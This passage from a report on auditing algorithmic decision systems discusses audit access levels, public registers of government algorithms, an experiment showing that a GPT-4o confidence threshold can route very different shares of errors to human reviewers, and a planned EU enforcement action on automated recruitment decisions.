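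This may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. WilmerHale is a law firm that advises companies on such risks, and its alert describes what the department might do rather than cases about hiring that the department has won.

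### What different kinds of access can show

New York's rules specify which ratios to publish but leave much of the method unspecified. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors must work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer who hires the auditor often rents the tool from a vendor, and neither normally has access to the vendor's training data or code.

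At the benefits agency, different kinds of access would answer different questions.

| What the examiner can use | What it could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing one detail of an invented claim changes the recommendation | Why it changes, rare faults, what caseworkers do |
| Documents | What the agency promised, and who approved the threshold | Whether staff followed the procedure |
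| Data | Error rates for different groups, if someone knows the right answers | How the software would treat unusual new claims |
| Model internals | Which factors drive the score, and where faults may lie | Whether a caseworker would notice a fault |
| Staff and decision logs | How long reviews took, what staff rejected and why | Whether decisions were right, unless someone decides them again |

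Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who sees only outputs is likely to miss serious faults, because the auditor has to guess which inputs will cause trouble. If the benefits software fails badly on one claim in 5,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random claims has an 82 percent chance of seeing no such failure. With access to the model's internal calculations, the auditor can search for inputs that produce bad results or examine parts of the system separately. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information such as the training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

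Their argument is strongest for large models with billions of internal values. For a points-based score like the one used in Polish job centres, reading the formula might be enough. In either case, staff and decision logs matter most for checking human review.

Vendors object that access to a model could reveal trade secrets. This is a fair reason not to publish the code, but a weaker one for keeping it from an auditor bound to confidentiality. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors test the model remotely while it stays on the developer's computers, or inspect it at the developer's offices. The EU's top court took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

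Security is a related concern. A copied model could end up with a competitor or criminals, and someone who knew exactly how benefits software detects fraud might avoid detection. Examiners can reduce the first risk by working on the developer's premises and the second by keeping their detailed findings confidential. Neither risk is a good reason to withhold a log of how long caseworkers spent on each file.

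Privacy is harder to deal with, particularly for logs and case files, which may contain claimants' medical details and show how individual employees work. An agency can replace names with codes and let examiners read the files on site. But an auditor needs to know people's race or sex to test for discrimination, and removing that information would create the same gap that weakened the New York audits.

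### How complete public registers are

Examiners can't audit a system unless they know it exists. UK government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held only 33 records in January 2025. Departments have added more since then, but the number of records does not show what share of the tools in use they cover. A department without a record may have no such tool, may have decided its tool is exempt, or may not have written the record yet.

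An examiner could estimate the share of tools that a register lists by checking it against tools found through other sources. If government contracts and freedom-of-information requests revealed 50 tools that should be on the register, and 20 of them were, the estimate would be about 40 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 28 to 54 percent. The true figure might be lower, because large purchased systems are probably easier to find, and more likely to be registered, than models that analysts built in-house.

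A published record can still omit important facts. The UK template lets departments leave the model specification blank for some bought-in systems, and records give the role of the person accountable for the tool but not their name.

New York City also publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. A state audit in 2026 criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State New York (2026). The city replied that its March list included a record number of tools. A list with a record number of tools can still omit those that agencies fail to report.

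### A setting that changed what reviewers saw

Organisations often save time by sending only uncertain outputs to a person. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, November 2026) shows why an examiner should find out how the system chooses which outputs to send. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels that human researchers had assigned. The model did this in eight configurations, including one that gave it examples to follow and another that asked it to reason step by step first.

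The eight configurations matched the human labels at similar rates, between 68.2 and 70.3 percent, but disagreed with one another on 24.3 percent of the questions. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, flagging an output for human review if a confidence score taken from the model was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of the outputs, depending on the configuration.

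Yorke's figures for two of the configurations allow a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer would have had a chance to catch, counting as an error any label that differs from the human one.

| | Default configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the human label | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Flagged for review | 36.0% (432 outputs) | 0.9% (about 11) |
| Match rate among outputs not flagged | 83.6% | 68.7% |
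| Total errors | About 365 | About 378 |
| Errors that would reach a reviewer | About 239 | About 6 |

A perfect reviewer could have corrected about 65 percent of the errors with the default configuration, but less than 2 percent with step-by-step reasoning, because almost none of the errors would have reached them. An auditor who compared only the accuracy figures would see a difference of about one percentage point. If the benefits agency applied such a rule to 10,000 claims, its caseworker might have either 90 or 4,100 files to review, depending on the configuration. At ten minutes per file, that would take 15 or 683 hours.

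The likely cause is that Yorke took the score from one point in the model's output. When the model reasoned before answering, that point could come before the final label, so the score might not have measured confidence in the label. The result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, but a real agency could make the same measurement mistake without noticing.

Choosing which results to count can also make a system look better than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, although no label had changed. Agreement did not prove that an answer was right, since on 191 questions all eight configurations agreed on a label different from the one the human researchers had given.

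### What official documents ask for

Yorke also read 37 documents on how public bodies should check AI, including laws, guidance and recommendations, 19 from the UK and 18 from EU institutions. Under both sets, organisations should test AI outputs and have people oversee them, but providers and public bodies mostly choose the measures and pass marks themselves. One UK framework's example of a pass mark is that reviewers find more than 80 percent of sampled outputs acceptable. A guide for public auditors recommends running the same prompt several times to see whether the answer changes.

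The documents did not consistently require organisations to report the problems the experiment revealed, such as labels that change between configurations or a review rule that flags almost nothing. They also seldom specified what should happen after a system fails a check. Consequences such as the AI Act's duty to suspend a system, or legal action under UK equality law, apply only to particular risks or duties.

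The study tested only one model on one task, sorting parliamentary questions, which differs from deciding whether someone gets benefits. The model, GPT-4o, is well behind current ones. Yorke ran 17 configurations but lost the raw outputs and kept usable labels and scores for only eight. No reviewer looked at the flagged outputs, so the estimates above show the most that review could have achieved. Yorke used AI to help classify passages in the documents and checked every entry personally, but did not report how far a second person would have agreed. The documents describe only what organisations should do, and the sample leaves out guidance from individual EU countries.

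### Why audits seldom test the reviewer

None of these examinations measured how many errors a human reviewer catches, partly because rules such as New York's require an audit of the tool itself. A vendor can test a tool once and sell it to 50 employers, but each employer has different recruiters, deadlines and instructions. Fifty tests of human review would cost far more than one test of the software, and a vendor's auditor would have no right to conduct them.

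An examiner testing reviewers would also need cases with known answers, which are as scarce in hiring as in bail decisions. The employer would have to let the examiner plant applications among real ones or watch staff work. The employer may not want to pay for this if a poor result could show that the human involvement it relies on in law is not meaningful.

The UK testing framework in Yorke's sample recommends checking whether override mechanisms work and whether users without technical training can recognise false, biased or irrelevant outputs. But the framework is only official guidance, and it does not set a number of errors that users must catch.

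Outsiders can test part of this without the employer's help. Researchers have long studied discrimination by sending employers matched fictional applications that differ only in a detail such as the name, and counting the invitations to interview. This tests the software and the recruiter together, so it cannot show which of them caused a difference. It also requires many applications. If employers invited 25 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, an impact ratio of 0.8, researchers would need about 1,100 applications from each group to detect the difference reliably. One employer would probably notice 2,200 fictional applicants, so the method works better across a whole industry.

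### Europe's planned action on recruitment

Regulators with the power to demand internal records could go further. On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, announced that its next coordinated enforcement action would concern automated decision-making in recruitment, including decisions made with AI. National authorities will decide in the coming weeks whether to take part, and the action will start in 2027.

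It will focus on tools that screen job candidates, and on enforcing Article 22 of the GDPR and the related right of access, which lets people ask for information about automated decisions. Authorities will therefore have to find out whether recruiters play a meaningful part in the decisions, a question that New York's bias audits do not cover.

In its announcement, the EDPB does not say how the authorities will investigate or how many will join. If they only send questionnaires, employers will describe their own oversight, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. But authorities can order an employer to hand over records. They could ask how often recruiters invited applicants the software had ranked low, and how long recruiters spent on the applications they rejected.
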